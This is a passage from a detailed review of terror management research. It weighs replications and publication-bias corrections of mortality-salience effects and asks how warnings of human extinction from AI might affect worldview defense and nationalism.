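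They repeated a 2012 study in which Trafimow and Hughes challenged the founders' suppression-and-rebound account, an idea borrowed from Wegner's work on white bears. People in that study produced more death-related words right after writing about death than after a delay.

Rife and colleagues preregistered their plan, and Trafimow and Hughes reviewed it. The sample was 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries, although the results section gives the number as 3,415. The students took part online, and the researchers randomly assigned them to write about death or dental pain. Half then went straight to a word task, while the others first read a short news article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions about it.

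The word task had two versions. Some students made five words out of a set of letters, as in the 2012 study. Others completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become words about death. Software counted the death-related answers.

Writing about death did bring it to mind, but the effect was small. Students in the death group completed 0.17 more death-related fragments than the dental pain group, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. In the version with loose letters, they made 0.06 more death-related words. In most laboratories, the number of death-related fragments completed varied by about one from student to student, so a difference of 0.17 is a standardized effect of a little under 0.2. Only two of the 22 laboratories individually found a significant difference in the fragment task.

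The delay reduced the number of death-related words. Students in the death group who first read about the hotel completed 0.20 fewer death-related fragments than those who went straight to the task, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.31. They also made 0.11 fewer death-related words from the loose letters. Trafimow and Hughes had found the same pattern, but with a stronger effect. In their 2012 study, students who wrote about death and had no delay made 0.36 more death-related words than everyone else, compared with 0.08 more in the replication.

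These figures also suggest that most of the reminder's effect had disappeared by the time students finished the article. If the groups were about the same size, students who had just written about death completed roughly 0.27 more death-related fragments than the dental pain group, and those who had then read the article completed only about 0.07 more.

This is a problem for the suppression-and-rebound account, which predicts that a distraction makes death-related words easier to recall. Rife and colleagues point out that their results look more like ordinary priming, in which thinking about any subject makes related words easier to recall for a short time. Someone who has just written about dogs may be quicker to think of "leash", and explaining this doesn't require a suppressed fear of dogs. If reminders of death work in the same way, there is less reason to think that the mind treats death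 differently from other subjects.

The results also raise questions about the delay in the standard experiment. If thoughts of death fade during the delay, researchers have been measuring worldview defense when the reminder is weakest. Rife and colleagues recommend removing the delay. Their evidence suggests that the woman on the train would have thought less about death as she read her email, not more.

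Defenders of the delay can cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Steinman and Updegraff, who concluded that studies with longer delays found higher death-thought accessibility. But those studies differed in more than the length of the delay, whereas Rife and colleagues randomly assigned students to a delay within the same experiment. They also found no consistent relationship between how long people spent on the article and how many death-related words they produced. In the version with loose letters, where the link was significant, people who spent longer on the article produced slightly fewer death-related words.

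The pandemic complicates these findings because the laboratories collected their data for about a year from spring 2020. Rife and colleagues thought that constant news of death might have made their effects larger. It could also have made them smaller, because if the news had already made everyone think about death, including the dental pain group, writing about it would have made less difference. It is harder to see why the pandemic would reverse the effect of a delay. A reversal like this could also have depended on what students did during the delay, since every laboratory used the same hotel article.

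The project did not measure worldview defense, so it cannot show whether a larger increase in death-related thoughts would have changed people's judgments, or whether such a change appears only after a delay. Rife and colleagues thought the standard tasks probably make people think of death without producing the changes in attitude that the theory predicts.

### Could something else explain the failures?

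Treger and colleagues discuss whether using online samples could explain the failure to find worldview defense. People on Mechanical Turk have a reason to work quickly and may have seen the same tasks before. Researchers also cannot control how long the delay lasts. Participants who are paid to be careful may also think about death calmly and rationally, which some earlier research suggests can prevent worldview defense.

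There is evidence against the idea that online testing explains the failed replications. Sætrevik and Sjåstad read all the answers from their American sample and found that 98% were relevant to the question. The Norwegian and Spanish students took part in person, as did most of the participants in one of Treger's five studies. Rife and colleagues showed that students who do the writing task online, with no experimenter present, still think more about death afterwards. Treger and colleagues also cite several online studies that did find effects of death reminders. Online testing may still weaken some later step in the process, but nobody has identified such a step.

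*Changed times* are harder to rule out. Klein's team collected its data between September 2016 and May 2017, a period that included Donald Trump's first election as president. At least one of the original authors had said they would not run the study at that time. Klein's team took steps to address this concern, and it accepts that reminders of death may affect worldview defense only in certain political climates or around disasters such as terrorist attacks. Comparing the team's laboratories cannot test this idea, because all of them were in the United States and collected data in the same months.

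The other failures came from different times and places, including Norway in 2015 and the United States in July 2019, so one unusual election cannot explain them all. A change in people everywhere since the 1990s could, but the theory's founders present the fear of death as a basic human motive, which should not disappear within a generation. If worldview defense does depend on the political climate, researchers would need to know which climates matter before using the early experiments to predict how people will respond to an extinction warning.

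Attitudes toward the United States may have changed as well. An essay that criticizes the country can threaten only people who are attached to it, and Americans who agree with the criticism may like its author. This would explain a weak effect in a divided country, and it fits the finding by Chatard and his colleagues that their estimates rose when they narrowed the sample to committed Americans. But the participants in Sætrevik and Sjåstad's American experiment clearly preferred the pro-American essay, so most of them still held the view it was meant to represent.

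Treger's studies also tested whether attachment to the country made a difference. In the first and third, people who endorsed American values disliked the hostile author more, but writing about death did not increase their dislike more than it did other people's. In the second, such a difference appeared only after the researchers also took self-esteem into account. The question did not arise in the Barcelona experiment, because its essay was about human beings and animals. Some reviewers suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about human uniqueness or fear death less. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, since their students had rated the essay almost exactly as Goldenberg's control group had. Those ratings show that the essay appealed to both groups about equally, but they don't measure how much the students feared death.

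The most plausible defense of the theory may be that the writing task is too weak, a possibility Rife and colleagues raise. If answering two questions about death leads people to complete, on average, less than a fifth of an extra death-related word, it may not produce measurable worldview defense even if the theory is correct. This would explain why Rife's laboratories detected an effect on thoughts of death while Klein's detected none on worldview defense.

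Accepting this explanation would weaken the earlier evidence, however. Sætrevik and Sjåstad cite a count in which about 80% of the published experiments used the same kind of writing task, often with fewer than 25 people in each condition, and reported large effects on average. If the task barely brings death to mind, those large effects need another explanation. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with an older defense of the theory. Treger and colleagues recount that, after an early failure to replicate, researchers decided that intense or blatant reminders of death could prevent worldview defense and that subtle ones worked better.

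The writing task makes people imagine their own bodies dying, so a headline warning of extinction might bring death to mind less than the task does, while a long film about the end of humanity could bring it to mind far more. Replications of the task cannot show how such a film would affect people, and they give no reason to expect that a passing headline would make people more nationalistic.

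## What remains of the published evidence after correcting for missing null results?

A small average effect may remain after the correction, but nobody can say which of the published findings are real. The recent replications repeated only a few versions of the experiment, and the literature contains hundreds of others, which measure outcomes from patriotism to shopping. A defender of the theory can fairly ask why a few failed replications should outweigh all those other studies.

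The best-known summary of that literature strongly favors the theory. Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of *r* = .35, according to Treger and colleagues. This is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75, so the average person reminded of death would score higher than about 77% of the control group. Yen and Cheng later reanalyzed the same experiments by region and found effects of .41 in American samples, .30 in European and Israeli samples and .26 in Asian ones. Even the Asian effect, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.54, is far above the *g* of 0.07 in Many Labs 4.

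### How small studies exaggerate an effect

A meta-analysis can average only the available studies, and researchers tend to publish significant results and leave the others unpublished. This publication bias distorts the average most when studies are small.

Suppose that a reminder of death increases worldview defense by a *d* of only 0.2, and that researchers run 100 experiments with 28 people in each group. Because the experiments are small, their results will vary widely around 0.2. Some will show a difference of 0.5 or more, and some will show one in the wrong direction. With only 56 people, a difference has to reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant. About 11 of the 100 experiments will reach it, and their average will be about 0.67. If journals publish only these, even a reader who collects every published study will overestimate the effect more than threefold.

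If the reminder of death does nothing, two or three of the 100 experiments will still reach significance in the predicted direction by chance, with an average effect of about 0.65. The published record would contain fewer studies, but the average effect would look almost the same. Larger samples mostly remove the problem. With 390 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true *d* of 0.2 four times out of five, and the significant results would average about 0.23.

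Researchers can cause a similar distortion without hiding a whole study. In what psychologists call p-hacking, they may measure several outcomes and report only the one that worked, or keep adding participants until the result becomes significant.

### Two narrower estimates

The meta-analysis by Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2023), *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, collected experiments that varied both a reminder of death and a reminder of a social norm, and estimated how much the norm changed the effect of thinking about death. The average of 64 estimates of that interaction was a *g* of 0.34, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.41. Treger and colleagues cite this number as evidence of a smaller overall effect, but it does not revise Burke's earlier figure because it measures only the interaction.

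Terror management theory predicts that a warning of human extinction from AI will increase support for precaution among people who value caution, so a campaigner might try to strengthen the effect by presenting caution as the social norm. When Schindler and colleagues corrected for publication bias and p-hacking, their estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, and several were no longer significant. They called for preregistered experiments with large samples, and until someone runs them, there is little evidence on whether the campaigner's approach would work.

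*The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on threat and political conservatism, puts the effect of death reminders on conservatism at an *r* of .08 to .13, or a *d* of roughly 0.16 to 0.26. That is a third of Burke's average or less.

### Correcting the whole literature

Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, tried to correct the literature as a whole. Each of their analyses covered between 643 and 825 studies, with an average of about 28 participants per group. No correction method is reliable in every situation, so they used several and compared the results. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, reanalyzed the data they shared. He helped develop z-curve, one of the methods they used, and disputes their conclusions on his blog, Replication Index.

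*Funnel-plot regression* corrects for missing studies by using the relationship between study size and result. A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its precision. Without publication bias, small studies scatter widely on both sides of the true effect and large ones cluster around it, so the points form a funnel. With bias, the small studies that found little or no effect are missing, and the remaining small studies show larger effects than the large ones do. The regression fits a line to this pattern and extends it to estimate the effect that a study large enough to have no sampling error would find.

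Chen's team fitted a straight line, which gave an estimate of −0.11 (interval −0.20 to −0.02), and a curve, which gave 0.25, according to Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses*. By convention, researchers use the curve only if the straight line shows a significant positive effect. The line did not, so Chen's team concluded that this method gave no evidence of an overall effect.

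The negative figure is hard to take literally, because it would mean that reminders of death usually have the opposite of the predicted effect, and only about 2% of the effects in the data were negative. It also depends on the largest effects. When Chen's team left out the top 10%, the estimate became positive (0.29, according to Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*). The largest effects came from the smallest studies, so they had made the line steeper and pulled its end below zero.

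*Selection models* estimate how much less often nonsignificant results are published, then give extra weight to those that are. According to Schimmack, Chen's model estimated that only 26% of nonsignificant results had made it into the data. The corrected average was a *g* of 0.36, equivalent to an *r* of .18, about half of Burke's figure. The model also estimated that true effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.72, so 95% of them would lie between −1.05 and 1.77. A reminder of death would therefore greatly strengthen worldview defense in some experiments and greatly weaken it in others.

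These figures depend on the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. Since the data contain almost no negative results, the model fills in the lower part of the curve with studies nobody has seen. Chen's team also assumed that a nonsignificant result in the wrong direction was as likely to be published as one in the right direction. When Schimmack dropped this second assumption, the average effect fell from 0.36 to −0.34. Because the estimate changes sign after one reasonable adjustment, it is a weak basis for predictions.

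*P-curve* uses only the p-values of significant results. If a reminder of death had no effect, those p-values would be spread evenly below .05, with 20% of them below .01. A real effect would put more of them below .01. That share rises with power, the probability that a study will reach significance given its sample size and the true effect. At 80% power, it would be about 74%.

Chen's p-curve showed more small p-values than chance would produce, which is evidence that at least some of the effects are real. But it put the average power of the significant studies at 25%, with an interval from 21% to 29%. If those studies were repeated exactly with new participants, about three in four would produce no significant result. P-curve also treats all studies as having the same power, which is unlikely to be true of 800 different experiments.

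*Z-curve* does not require that assumption. It converts each significant result into a z-score, a measure of the strength of the evidence that must reach 1.96 to count as significant. If studies had 80% power, their z-scores would peak around 2.8. Soto and Schimmack (2026), in *An Average Power Primer*, repeated Chen's z-curve analysis and found a peak right at 1.96, a steep drop after it and few scores above 4. This shape implies an average power of 19% for the significant studies, with an interval from 12% to 25%.

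Z-curve also estimates the average power of all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones. The estimate here was 8%, with an interval from 5% to 17%. If reminders of death had no effect, 5% of studies would still reach significance by chance, so the lower end of the interval is what we would expect if none of the studies had a real effect to detect.

Sorić's formula converts this figure into the largest possible share of false findings. Suppose 17% of 1,000 studies reached significance. In the worst case, 126 of the 1,000 tested a real effect and all detected it, while the other 874 tested an effect that does not exist and about 44 of those reached significance by chance. Those 44 would make up 26% of the 170 significant results. At a power of 8% the worst case is a little under 60%, and at 5% it is 100%. These percentages are upper limits, not estimates of how many findings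 are false.

An earlier z-curve analysis, Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022), estimated that average power was 14% and that at most 32% of significant results were false positives, though the confidence interval for that maximum extended to 71%. The analysis used software to extract every test result from the articles, including tests that had little to do with the theory.

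Z-curve's figure for unpublished studies is its least secure result. The method assumes that researchers left failed studies unpublished and did not p-hack the rest. If they did p-hack, there may be fewer unpublished failures than the method estimates. In Schimmack's reanalysis of willpower research, the equivalent figure was 17% if failures had gone unpublished and 49% if p-hacking had produced the excess of barely significant results.

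### Where Chen's team and Schimmack disagree

Chen and colleagues concluded that "there must be some nonzero underlying effects" in the literature, although most studies were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They based this on p-curve analysis, selection models, the statistical power of the significant studies and a method that gives priority to larger studies. They advised future replicators to assume an *r* of .18 and to follow expert guidance strictly.

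Schimmack's conclusion was much harsher. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, he argued that more than 800 significant results do not rule out that reminders of death have no effect, because the interval for average power starts at 5%. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared the field dead in July 2025 and a week later published a rebuttal by Steven Heine, one of Chen's co-authors, titled *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

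The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Chen and colleagues accept that many of the findings are probably false. Soto and Schimmack accept that the significant studies would replicate more often than chance. The interval for those studies' power starts at 12%, which would be hard to explain if all the findings were false.

The analyses disagree about whether the true effect varies between studies. If it varies as widely as Chen's selection model suggests, the average is a poor guide to any particular experiment. Some designs would produce large effects, and the failed replications might have happened to repeat weak ones. If the effect hardly varies, no design would produce a much larger effect than the others, and the failed replications are a good guide to the remaining studies.

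Schimmack traced much of the disagreement to the use of different data sets. Chen's team had used one to estimate effect sizes and another, taken from the main statistical test in each study, for p-curve and z-curve. In *Assumption Checking*, he compared the results of the same methods on both data sets.

| Method | Effect-size data | Main-test data |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel-plot regression, straight line | −0.11 | 0.01 |
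| Selection model, average effect | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Selection model, spread of true effects | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Z-curve, average power of significant studies | 54% | 20% |

The evidence for large differences between studies comes almost entirely from the effect-size data. In his later post, Schimmack blamed a coding mistake. Researchers who compare two groups may report either a *t* statistic or an *F* statistic, which is the square of *t*. He says Chen's team entered *F* values as if they were *t* values. In an experiment with 28 people per group, a *t* of 2.5 corresponds to a *d* of 0.67. The same result reported as an *F* is 6.25, and mistaking that for a *t* would give a *d* of 1.67. The mistake would inflate the average and exaggerate the differences between studies, because it enlarges strong results more than weak ones. When Schimmack calculated effect sizes from the main-test data,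 the selection model gave an average of 0.17 and a spread of 0.17.

If he is right, Chen's recommended *r* of .18 is about twice as large as it should be, and most of the variation disappears. The claim appears on a blog and has not been peer-reviewed, but the data are public, so anyone can check it by comparing a sample of the coded values with the original articles.

Schimmack has been inconsistent about whether the studies vary in power. In *R.I.P Terror Management*, he compared a model in which every study had the same power with one in which power varied. The two fitted about equally well, and he concluded that there was no evidence of real variation except in 15 studies with extremely strong results. This does not rule out variation. In their 2026 article, Soto and Schimmack wrote that the studies do vary in power, because those with significant results had higher average power than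 the literature as a whole.

The model with equal power put the power of nearly all the studies at 12%, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2 for an experiment with 28 people per group. Schimmack calls effects of this kind negligible. They are too small for the usual sample to detect reliably, but even this model does not imply that reminders of death have no effect.

The larger studies suggest an even smaller effect. If the true *d* were 0.36, studies with 400 to 1,000 participants should have z-scores averaging between 3.6 and 5.7. Their average was 2.87, barely above the 2.45 for studies with up to 50 people. After correcting for selection, Schimmack estimated the true average for the larger studies at about 1.2, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.1. Researchers may use large samples when they expect weak effects, so this estimate could understate the effect in other designs. Still,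 it is close to the result of Many Labs 4, where results were not selected for significance.

A corrected average this small could also be an artifact. Schimmack simulated 1,000 literatures of 100 studies each, in which no real effect existed and researchers hid most of their failures. The selection model still returned an average effect of 0.08, and its interval excluded zero in 97% of cases. He matched the simulation to the willpower studies, so it applies only loosely here, but the 0.10 in the main-test data is close to what the model can return when no real effect exists.

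Chen and colleagues thought the research had improved because studies published after psychologists began reforming their methods in 2011 showed adequate evidence on the p-curve and somewhat higher power. For studies published after 2015, however, Schimmack still could not rule out that all of the findings were false. After he accounted for sample size, the year of publication made no difference to the strength of the evidence.

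The 15 strongest studies may be the best place to look for real effects. Their z-scores are above 6, which Schimmack thinks neither chance nor p-hacking could produce, though a calculation error or fraud could. Another place to look may be studies that used more than one delay between the reminder of death and the outcome. Chen's team found higher power in these studies in an earlier version of *Managing the terror of publication bias*, a preregistered p-curve analysis of 860 studies. That result is hard to reconcile with Rife and colleagues' finding that a delay reduces thoughts of death, and other differences between the studies could explain the higher power.

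If an extinction warning had an effect of *d* = 0.1, the average reader would score higher than about 54% of people who had not seen it. The difference would be nearly impossible to notice in one audience, though it could matter if the warning reached millions of people. The effect would be larger only if extinction warnings belonged to a group of unusually powerful reminders of death, and the published studies do not show that such a group exists.

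## Do thoughts of human extinction act like thoughts of one's own death?

Thoughts of extinction may act differently, but few researchers have checked. Nearly all the experiments described so far reminded people of their own deaths, and only a few have asked people to imagine death on a larger scale. One found that doing so weakened worldview defense, another found no measurable effect, and the rest measured other reactions or asked about the death of a nation instead of the species. The Oregon Research Institute's project *The End of the World*, which began in May 2025, will run national surveys and test risk messages. Its investigators call the existing literature "scanty".

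### An apocalyptic film in Bern

Rihs and colleagues tested whether thoughts of extinction act like an ordinary reminder of death or undermine worldview defense. They showed participants an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video, combined the videos with a reminder of death, and measured death-thought accessibility and worldview defense.

The destructive video is needed to tell whether a difference between the effects of the apocalyptic and neutral videos comes from the idea of extinction or simply from watching things being destroyed.

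Death came to mind most easily for participants who had both watched the apocalyptic video and received the reminder of death. Their worldview defense fell, although the stronger-defense prediction implies that it should have been the highest. In a conference poster on the experiment, *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense*, Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2024) added that death thoughts and worldview defense did not diverge in this way when the reminder accompanied the destructive video. They took this as a sign that the effect is specific to extinction.

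They interpret the results to mean that thoughts of extinction strengthen proximal defenses but undermine distal ones, because defending a culture no longer offers symbolic immortality. The claim about distal defenses follows from the theory. The claim about proximal defenses is odd, because death-related words should come to mind less easily while those defenses are working. High accessibility suggests that the defenses had failed or ended, or that people were still thinking about the film.

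In that last case, worldview defense may only have been delayed. The destructive video is some evidence against this, since scenes of destruction should also be hard to stop thinking about. But the end of the world may hold people's attention longer than a smaller disaster does.

The finding on accessibility is easier to believe. Rife and colleagues found that even a short writing task brings death to mind, and a film in which everyone dies should add to the effect through ordinary priming.

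The fall in worldview defense is harder to accept, because the large replications found that reminders of death barely raised worldview defense, which leaves little for a film to remove. A fall would also be hard to detect, because an experimenter would have to compare the reminder's effect after the apocalyptic film with its effect after a neutral one. Suppose the reminder raises worldview defense by a *d* of 0.2 and the apocalyptic film cancels the increase. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total. If the reminder had a medium effect of 0.5, about 125 people per group would be enough. With 28 per group, which is typical of this literature, the experimenter would detect even that larger difference only about one time in four. Unless the Bern experiment was much larger than usual, its result for worldview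 defense could easily be due to chance, and any real effect is probably smaller than the measured one.

The experiment also differs from an ordinary extinction warning. The striking results come from people who both watched the apocalyptic video and were reminded of their own death. A person who reads that AI could kill everyone receives only the warning, and may or may not go on to think about her own death. She is more like the people who watched the video without the reminder, and the researchers do not claim that the video alone reduced worldview defense.

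### Writing about the end of all human life

In the first of their five studies, Treger and colleagues used a method closer to the standard one. They recruited 203 Americans through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to one of four writing tasks. Fifty-five wrote about their own death, 41 wrote about dental pain, 47 imagined that "all human life suddenly comes to an end", and 60 imagined losing all their friends and family. After a delay, all of them rated the author of an anti-American essay. The researchers expected thoughts of the end of the world and of losing all relationships to produce as much worldview defense as thoughts of one's own death.

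The study found no significant differences among the people who had written about the end of the world, the loss of their relationships or dental pain, so it merged these three groups into a single comparison group of 162. In effect, human extinction became part of the control condition. The merged group rated the critic of America an average of 3.56 on a seven-point scale, and the people who had written about their own death rated him 3.55.

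Writing about extinction had no more detectable effect on worldview defense than writing about dental pain, and writing about one's own death had no detectable effect either. But the extinction and dental pain groups were small, with 47 people in one and 41 in the other, so the researchers could reliably detect a difference between them only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. They would probably have missed a moderate effect of extinction, and merging the groups would have hidden it.

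One result in the study is very weak evidence that thoughts of extinction produced more worldview defense than thoughts of personal death. In a regression that also included age, people who had written about the end of the world rated the critic 2.14 points lower than people who had written about their own death (*p* = .045), a very large gap on a seven-point scale. But the model as a whole was not significant (*p* = .13) and explained about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The 95% interval for the gap, 0.05 to 4.23 points, barely excluded zero, and the researchers ran many other tests on the same data.

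The model raises a further doubt because it allowed the effect of the writing task to change with age, so the gap of 2.14 points applies only at one age. The standard error is about three times what a simple comparison of groups this size would give. That would happen if the researchers had entered age in years without first subtracting the average, in which case the 2.14 points is the estimated gap between people aged zero, although the youngest participant was 18.

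### What do people think about when they imagine extinction?

The Bern researchers' explanation assumes that people who imagine extinction notice the loss of everything that would have come after them, but people may think mostly about the deaths. According to the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with catastrophic risks, many researchers think extinction would be much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover, because humanity's future could be very long and very good. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, and he predicted that most people would not see extinction as so much worse.

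*The Psychology of Existential Risk* examined how 2,507 people from the British and American public and British student samples judge human extinction. They agreed that extinction should be prevented, but did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors to recover. More of them considered it uniquely bad when the researchers asked about an animal species, described an extinction with less direct harm, or told them to consider the long-term consequences. The researchers concluded that people mainly focus on the immediate deaths.

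These were moral judgments, and a person may be shaken by the prospect of human extinction without judging it uniquely bad. Still, if most people think first of the deaths, a brief extinction warning may act much like any other reminder of mass death. It would threaten symbolic immortality only if something made the reader think about the long future without people. A film may prompt that thought when a writing task or a headline does not. This could reconcile the Bern result with the lack of a difference in Treger's study, though nobody has tested the explanation.

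### Believers in an immortal soul

If extinction is frightening partly because it destroys symbolic immortality, people who expect to live on in another world should find it easier to accept. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues reported five studies of this idea in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*. The studies measured how far people accepted or resisted an article predicting the end of humanity, rather than worldview defense. Resisting the article is closer to the proximal defense of deciding that the danger is not real, which warnings of extinction from AI also have to overcome.

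*Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes the procedure. Participants answered questions about their religion in a screening survey weeks beforehand, so that they would not connect it with the experiment. They were then led to think the experiment was about personality and the evaluation of scientific articles. In the first study, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to the prediction than people who did not. In the second, 81 people also read an unrelated scientific article, which believers and nonbelievers accepted about equally, so believers were not simply more trusting of science in general.

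Lifshin thinks the belief itself protects people. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe in a soul, and believers differ from nonbelievers in other ways. Some believers may already expect the world to end. Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us* reports on surveys of 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, in which almost a third of the Americans expected the world to end in their lifetimes. A person whose religion teaches that the end is near would find an article about human extinction easy to accept, whatever its effect on her fear of death. Comparing it with an unrelated article cannot rule this out.

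The next three studies avoid part of the problem because the researchers randomly assigned what people thought about before reading the article. They reasoned that believers also want to leave something behind on earth, and that believers who had just thought about this would have more to lose from the end of the world. In the third study, some of the 80 participants first completed a questionnaire that brought symbolic immortality to mind. Believers who had completed it agreed with the article less than believers who had not.

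The fourth study, with 144 people, comes closest to comparing the two kinds of thought. One group received the symbolic-immortality questionnaire, another thought about their own death and a third thought about severe dental pain. Believers agreed with the article significantly less after thinking about symbolic immortality, meaning what they would leave behind, than after thinking about death or dental pain. Thinking about their own death did not make them resist the article's forecast.

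People may dread extinction simply because they would lose their friends and children, an objection Scheffler met by turning to a story about infertility. To address it, the researchers set the disaster in the last study, with 74 people, 50 to 200 years in the future, which Lifshin said would spare participants' friends, relatives and even the grandchildren they expected to have. Believers were still more accepting of the disaster than nonbelievers, and the symbolic-immortality questionnaire still made believers more resistant to it.

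All five studies found what the researchers had predicted, but their samples of 74 to 144 people are small for detecting an effect that depends on both a person's beliefs and a randomly assigned questionnaire. If each study had an even chance of reaching significance, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. Five successes could mean that the effect is large, or that the researchers left out studies or analyses that failed. The corrections for publication bias in the wider literature make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

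Campaigners often ask their audience to think of future generations. If the effects are real, this may make believers less willing to accept that humanity could end, as a roughly similar prompt did in these studies. But accepting that the world may end is different from wanting to prevent it, and a frightened nonbeliever who disputes the forecast may still support precautions.

### Imagining the death of a whole country

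Other researchers have asked people to imagine the death of their nation, a method they call *collective mortality salience*. This scenario isn't human extinction, because people in other nations survive. But the people who share a participant's culture die, and so does the nation that is supposed to outlast her.

*The effects of personal and collective mortality salience on individualism* (Kashima, Halloran and colleagues, 2004) compared Australians with Japanese. Some participants answered the standard questions about their own death. Others imagined a meteorite killing everyone in their country, then described what would happen to them and their compatriots and how the thought made them feel. A control group answered questions about watching television. The researchers then measured individualism, which previous research had found to be stronger in Australia than in Japan. They predicted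 that reminders of death would strengthen people's attachment to their own culture's values, making Australians more individualistic and Japanese less so. The results matched this prediction only among people with low self-esteem. The researchers also found "preliminary evidence" that, in Japan, imagining the death of the whole country had a greater impact than imagining one's own death.

In her doctoral dissertation, *Investigation of personal and collective mortality threats in individualistic and collectivist cultures*, Munns (2012) looked for a similar pattern with a standard measure of worldview defense. She assigned 172 American and 136 Russian students to write about their own death, the death of everyone in their country in a natural disaster, or dental pain. She used a natural disaster instead of the meteorite because she thought it was more plausible. After completing a mood checklist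 and a questionnaire on individualism, the students read one essay praising their country and one criticizing it, and rated each author on 15 positive and 15 negative traits. Munns expected the thought of everyone in their country dying to affect Russians more, because she took their culture to be more collectivist, and the thought of personal death to affect Americans more.

For each author, Munns subtracted the negative trait ratings from the positive ones. Her reported averages give the usual gap between the patriotic author and the critic.

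| Writing task | Gap among Americans | Gap among Russians |
|---|---|---|
| Dental pain | 38.8 | 19.4 |
| Own death | 29.2 | 36.5 |
| Death of everyone in the country | 21.2 | 21.4 |

Russians seem to have shown ordinary worldview defense after a reminder of personal death, and no effect after imagining the death of their country. Among Americans, both reminders narrowed the gap, and the death of the country narrowed it more. Munns had predicted the opposite in both countries. The pattern resembles the Bern result, since people who imagined the end of their nation did not defend it more than the control group did, and the Americans defended it less.

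The differences are not reliable enough to support that conclusion. Munns analyzed the ratings of each author separately, in eight sets of tests, rather than testing the gaps themselves, and found no consistent effect of the writing tasks. Her clearest result of this kind was that Americans who had imagined the death of their country rated the patriotic author about 0.4 standard deviations lower than the control group did (*p* = .02). But the overall comparison of the three American groups on that measure was not significant (*p* = .07). When students rated how positively they felt about each author on a nine-point scale, the writing tasks made no significant difference in either country.

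Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the American result. Munns measured self-esteem before the writing tasks, and the control group scored higher than the students who then imagined the death of their country. Students with higher self-esteem rated the patriotic author more favorably. When Munns controlled for self-esteem, the evidence that the writing tasks worked differently in the two countries weakened (*p* rose from .08 to .14).

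Munns's comparison between cultures assumed that the Russian students were more collectivist than the Americans, but on her questionnaire they were not. She also did not check whether imagining a national disaster had brought death to mind. Her explanations for the lack of a consistent effect included a delay that was too short and the Arab Spring, which took place during much of her data collection and might have made students more tolerant of people who criticize their country. Her data neither support nor rule out these two explanations.

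*How collective and personal mortality salience impacts antagonism against worldview-threatening others* (2020) reports an experiment with 115 people in Japan. The researchers combined reminders of personal or collective death with a prompt that strengthened participants' sense of belonging to a group, then measured hostility toward people who threatened their worldview. They expected the prompt to reduce hostility toward a critic from within the group more after a reminder of personal death than after one of collective death. The prompt's effect depended on the kind of death, and participants were most tolerant when they were aware of a crisis threatening the group that gave them their identity. Because the participants were divided among several combinations of prompts, the result is at most a hint that danger to a whole group can soften reactions to its critics.

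It is uncertain whether imagining mass death reliably brings death to mind. *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?* (Leung, Chew and Caltabiano, 2024) compared prompts about a severe pandemic, a mild pandemic, personal death and dental treatment. In the first of its two studies, which had 203 participants, even the standard task about personal death did not significantly increase the number of death-related words they completed. A study of that size can easily miss an increase as small as the one Rife and colleagues found.

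### Which prediction do the results favor?

The prediction of *weaker defense* has the most evidence. The Bern participants thought of death more and defended their worldview less, as the prediction requires. Munns's American students showed a similar tendency, as did the Japanese participants whose group was in danger. But these results came from different kinds of threat, and two of the three are weak. The proposed explanation is also untested, because none of these experiments established whether participants had come to doubt that their culture would last. If that doubt is the cause, believers in an immortal soul should go on defending their worldview after an apocalyptic film. Lifshin and colleagues measured soul belief and the Bern researchers measured worldview defense, but testing this explanation would require measuring both in the same people.

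The prediction of stronger defense relies on Kashima's preliminary finding in Japan, which concerned individualism rather than hostility to critics, and on the doubtful regression in Treger's study. Munns looked for stronger worldview defense among Russians who imagined the death of their country, but their defense was weaker than that of Russians who wrote about their own death and about the same as that of the control group.

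None of the experiments tested *identification with humanity*. Asking people to imagine the death of one nation provides little evidence about their attachment to the species, and the other experiments measured acceptance of a forecast or attitudes toward a culture and its critics. The Japanese participants' tolerance could reflect identification with humanity, but it could also mean that the group being criticized had come to matter less to them, which would be evidence for weaker defense.

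The results also fit a fourth possibility, that neither kind of thought has much effect on worldview defense. Treger's participants rated the critic of America almost identically whatever they had written about, and Munns found no consistent differences in 308 students. Munns's study may be less distorted by publication bias than most because it was a dissertation, which she could submit whatever she found. The large replications of the standard experiment also support this possibility. If it is correct, the drop in worldview defense in Bern was probably due to chance, and a warning about AI may bring death to mind for a few minutes without changing what its readers think of their country.

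## Do death reminders and shared threats make people more nationalistic?

Some experiments have found that reminders of death increase support for national leaders and for violence against a country's enemies, but most were small. In the largest experiments on climate change, a threat to everyone, reminders of it have had little effect on hostility toward other groups.

Nationalism matters here because rival states want AI. An extinction warning could reduce a reader's support for precaution if it made her more nationalistic and her nationalism then convinced her that her country must build powerful AI before its rivals do.

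### Support for President Bush

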